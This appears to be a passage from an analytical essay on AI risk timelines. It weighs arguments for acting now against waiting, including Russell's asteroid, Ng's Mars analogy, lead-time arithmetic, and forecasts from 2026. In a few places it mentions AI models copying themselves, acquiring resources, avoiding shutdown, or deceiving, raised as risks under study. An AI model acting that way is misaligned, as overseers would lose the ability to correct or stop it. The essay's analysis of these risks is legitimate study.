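News about AI progress might not bring the sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would reduce the disagreement. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, learning whether it happened would be expected to narrow the gap between their risk estimates by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

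Participants also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, eight said it would lower their estimate and four said it would make no difference.

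The concerned group was split on this too. A participant called Vincent would raise their estimate to 60%, because AI that could transform the economy would probably be powerful enough to destroy the world. Another, Stella, would lower theirs to 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, so growth that fast would mean people had learned to control very capable AI.

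## From "dangerous if built" to "act now"

A sceptic who expects AI to displace humanity in 2450 could accept all three of Grace's claims and still see no reason to pay for safety research this year. People would have four centuries in which to do it. To get from "this would be dangerous if anyone built it" to "people should act now", an author needs three more premises:

1. There is a substantial chance that the AI will arrive within the lead time, meaning the time it takes to prepare an adequate defence.
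2. Work done now will help more than the same work done later.
3. The benefit is worth the cost of acting.

A timeless reconstruction contains none of these premises, and adding "By 2070" doesn't supply them. Carlsmith's 65% is the chance that APS systems become feasible in the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, so it settles the first premise only for someone who thinks preparing takes 49 years.

### Russell's asteroid

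Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that AI researchers build machines to pursue fixed objectives, that nobody can specify those objectives completely and correctly, and that a superhuman machine with the wrong objective could be catastrophic. Some of his colleagues replied that such machines were too far off to worry about. Russell responded that when to start work depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive.

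In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, he gives the example of a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. People would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody can say in advance how much time the work needs.

The argument for acting now is that a catastrophe may come at some date, that preparing for it may take all the time remaining, and that starting late could be fatal, while starting early would at worst waste some effort. It does not require the date to be near. Robin Hanson's 2020 review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, quotes Russell putting his own timeline at about eighty years. Russell expected "some breathing space" because AI still needed several major breakthroughs.

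The asteroid comparison makes the other premises look easier to establish than they are. Astronomers would know what was coming and when, and that a small push decades before impact can do as much as a large one in the last year, so early work would be worth more than late work. Nobody in 2019 knew as much about superhuman AI. The comparison does show that distance in time alone is no reason to wait.

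### Ng's Mars

Andrew Ng's objection was about productivity as well as distance. In February 2015 Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes him saying that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively.

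Ng could therefore accept that some future AI would be dangerous. He rejected the first premise because he thought such AI was centuries away, and the second because he saw nothing useful to do yet. He was less opposed to the third. A year later, he said at a San Francisco conference that he didn't object to other people starting committees to study the problem, though he didn't want to be on one (Fortune, 2016).

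Russell considers the analogy false because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but researchers are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Overpopulation on Mars would build up over generations, so colonists could track it and respond as it grew, but they would need air as soon as they landed. Ng's comparison to overpopulation works if the danger from AI grows gradually and visibly, while Russell's comparison to air works if people have to be ready before the first dangerous system exists. Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about much the same question.

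Russell's version doesn't fully answer Ng's objection. The planners of a Mars trip know that people need oxygen, so they can build the tanks in advance. Ng complained that he wouldn't have known what to build. That was reasonable in 2015, but it is much less convincing now that researchers can study deception and resistance to shutdown in existing models.

Ng's dates have also changed. In February 2026 he said AGI was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. AGI isn't the same as AI that turns evil, so he may not have changed his mind about the danger. But a wait of decades, unlike one of centuries, could easily be shorter than the time it takes to prepare.

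### Two people with the same lead time

Suppose two people agree that humanity needs 15 years to prepare for superhuman AI. They also agree that the AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives before then and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no chance if it arrives later. One thinks the AI has an 80% chance of arriving within those 15 years, while the other puts the chance at 10%.

For the first person, the risk from AI arriving before preparation is finished is 0.80 × 10%, or 8 percentage points. For the second, it is 0.10 × 10%, or 1 point. The first person therefore sees eight times as much reason for alarm, even though they agree on how dangerous the AI is.

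Now suppose that preparing takes 60 years, and that the two people put the chance of the AI arriving by then at 95% and 90%. The figures become 9.5 and 9 points, so the gap shrinks from 7 points to half a point, although neither person has changed their mind about when the AI will arrive. If the second person expected no such AI for 200 years, a 60-year lead time would not shrink the gap.

These figures measure how much of the danger comes too soon, which isn't the same as how much an early start would help. If preparation is useless until it is finished, work that begins today can't protect anyone from an AI that arrives in ten years. Putting the work off for a decade would matter only if the AI arrived between 15 and 25 years from now. Suppose the first person gives that period 10% and the second gives it 40%:

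| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 15 years | 80% | 10% |
| Arrival in the ten years after that | 10% | 40% |
| Risk that comes before preparation is finished, if work starts now | 8 points | 1 point |
| Risk added by starting ten years late, if unfinished preparation is useless | 1 point | 4 points |
| Risk added by starting ten years late, if protection grows steadily as the work proceeds | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |

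The last row assumes that the AI is equally likely to arrive at any time within each period. If only finished preparation counts, the person who expects the AI *later* loses more by waiting, but if a half-finished defence gives half the protection, the person who expects it soon loses more.

A near date is a strong reason to start a 15-year programme only if its early years are useful on their own. Otherwise it is a reason to look for something quicker, or to delay the AI until the slow work is done. This may be part of why people who expect dangerous AI very soon so often propose a pause.

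### The case for waiting

Hanson thinks Russell asks for far too much, too early. In his view, people don't know even roughly how distant future AI systems will be organised. They might be many small services, for example, none of which acts on the whole world. Engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent its particular failures, and he asks why they can't do that again. He compares Russell's warning to a warning in the year 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons. He advises collecting general resources and waiting until people know more.

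The year 1500 is too early for the comparison, since eighty years before the first atomic bomb was 1865. But physicists hadn't discovered radioactivity by 1865, so technical work on nuclear safety would have been hopeless then too, and Hanson's point still holds. He is optimistic because he expects people to know "a lot more a decade beforehand". For that to help, they would have to recognise that the last decade had begun, and a decade would have to be long enough.

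In a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord gave reasons both for acting now and for waiting. The main reason to wait was what he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then find that it was the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

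Other work gains from an early start. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner saves more. Training early in a career is useful for longer. An hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, as the recruits bring in others. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding more workers at the end can't replace the missing years. Ord was least sure of this last point, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

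He concluded that people should begin by building up skills, money and influence, and leave most of the direct research for later. That advice depended on his estimate, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was at least 25 to 35 years away. Recruitment can multiply a hundredfold only if it has time to grow, and research stops being nearsighted once the systems are close enough to study. The second premise is therefore true of only some kinds of work, and the arrival date determines which.

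Ord took up the subject again in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), arguing that governments can't wait for the uncertainty about dates to clear up. It probably won't until the events are imminent, when only blunt, hurried responses will be possible. Similarly, a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't carry on as if it won't.

Ord also defends slow projects. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord gives a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He suspects that governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, and that specialists may do too little to prepare for it arriving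 late.

Slow work is a difficult case for both sides. It has to start early to be finished in time, as Russell argues, but it is also the work most likely to be unfinished if advanced AI arrives early.

### What acting costs

Whether it is worth acting now depends on what "acting" means. Russell's book quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who joked that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary parts of the problem, without panicking or banning AI research. If that is all anyone wants, the date hardly matters.

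Hanson points out that Russell is actually asking for much more. Russell wants the whole field to stop building machines that optimise simple fixed objectives and instead build ones that work out what humans prefer. Hanson calls this "a huge and expensive change".

In the table above, even the person who expects AI later would add 1.8 points of risk by waiting ten years, if unfinished preparation gives some protection. Avoiding that much risk of existential catastrophe would easily justify paying a few thousand researchers. It might not justify halting an industry for a decade, which would also postpone whatever medicines and wealth AI would have produced. Bostrom's calculations show that the case for a halt can also depend on whether one counts only people already alive.

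People can favour drastic measures without expecting transformative AI soon. In July 2026 Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, and that he supported a moratorium on superintelligence. He thinks humanity hasn't established that it could build superintelligence safely or that anyone has the legitimacy to build it. Both reasons would apply in any year.

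### "By 2070" and "around 2070"

"By 2070" sets an upper limit. If somebody builds an APS system next year, Carlsmith's first premise comes true next year. But a reader may take the phrase to mean "around 2070" and conclude that we have more than forty years left to prepare.

Two forecasters could both have agreed with Carlsmith's 65% in 2021 and still disagreed widely about timing, which matters for planning. Suppose one gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2036 and the other gave 5%. If preparation takes 15 years and an unprepared world faces a 10% risk, the first would have expected 5 percentage points of risk from arrival before the world was prepared, and the second half a point.

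Forecasts that name a single year cause similar confusion. Ord describes one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. Ord thinks that almost anyone who heard this summarised as "four years" would take it to mean three to five years. He writes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will understand it as a median.

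The title of *AI 2027* caused confusion about its forecast. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### How short "long" became

In an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described how the debate had shifted. Before ChatGPT, Toner recalls, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once because safety research, better security and international agreements could take years or decades. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next 30 years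 or so, and thought preparing would be a waste of time. Toner considers this a perfectly sensible disagreement. In 2016, one author took 8,500 words to justify giving advanced AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

By 2025, according to Ord's summary of the essay, many firm believers in long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. That forecast used to count as short, and people gave it as the reason to start preparing. Someone who holds it today and still thinks preparation is premature needs a different argument, perhaps that preparing takes less time than people once thought, or that the AI wouldn't be very dangerous.

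A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that timelines considered "long" had become short only among the tech people Toner knows. The commenter wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their job. They laughed, and one replied "not in our lifetimes".

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define automated coding as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave only slightly earlier dates.

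Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Under the most aggressive of the forecasters' August models, the chance of AI contributing that much by November was less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

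The METR estimate influenced them more than any other evidence. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some rely on companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff.

Recent experience gives some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, but AI experts and Todd himself had underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. But 18 months is a short record, and it can't show who is right about 2040.

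| Who made the forecast in 2026 | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus forecasters, July | The first general AI system | Median of November 2030 |
| Ord, speaking to Wiblin, July | AI able to take over the world, with science and technology advancing at least twice as fast | Median of 2038 |
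| LEAP's experts, April and May | AGI for non-physical work, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | Median of 2050 |
| Ng, as PYMNTS reported, February | AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | Decades away |

The milestones differ so much that several of these forecasts could come true together. Ord's is the most useful for judging urgency, because he chose his definition to mark the deadline for solving alignment. He is far from the most alarmed person in the table, yet his median of 2038 means a better-than-even chance of arrival within 15 years. In the earlier example, that would put more than 5 percentage points of risk inside the lead time.

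Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. They base this on their forecast and three other claims: companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position, and China could probably steal the training method. A reader who accepted their dates but thought a few months of careful work would make the system safe would have little reason to support a long pause.

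### Whether a nearer date worries people more

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a warning about AI job losses frightens people more when the predicted date is nearer, in an experiment on 2,440 American adults summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read nothing about timing.

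Earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the fourth, which hadn't. The people who had read one were more concerned about unemployment from technology, but their views on policy were no different.

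In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the group given a forecast of 2060 worried significantly more about job loss than people who had read no forecast. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and a significant result in one group doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast did.

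The survey ran in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away and AI agents were much weaker than they are now, so setting dates might work differently today. People may also react differently to a warning about extinction than to one about jobs. But if credibility does explain the result, campaigners face a trade-off, because the dates that give the strongest reason to hurry may be the hardest for the public to believe.
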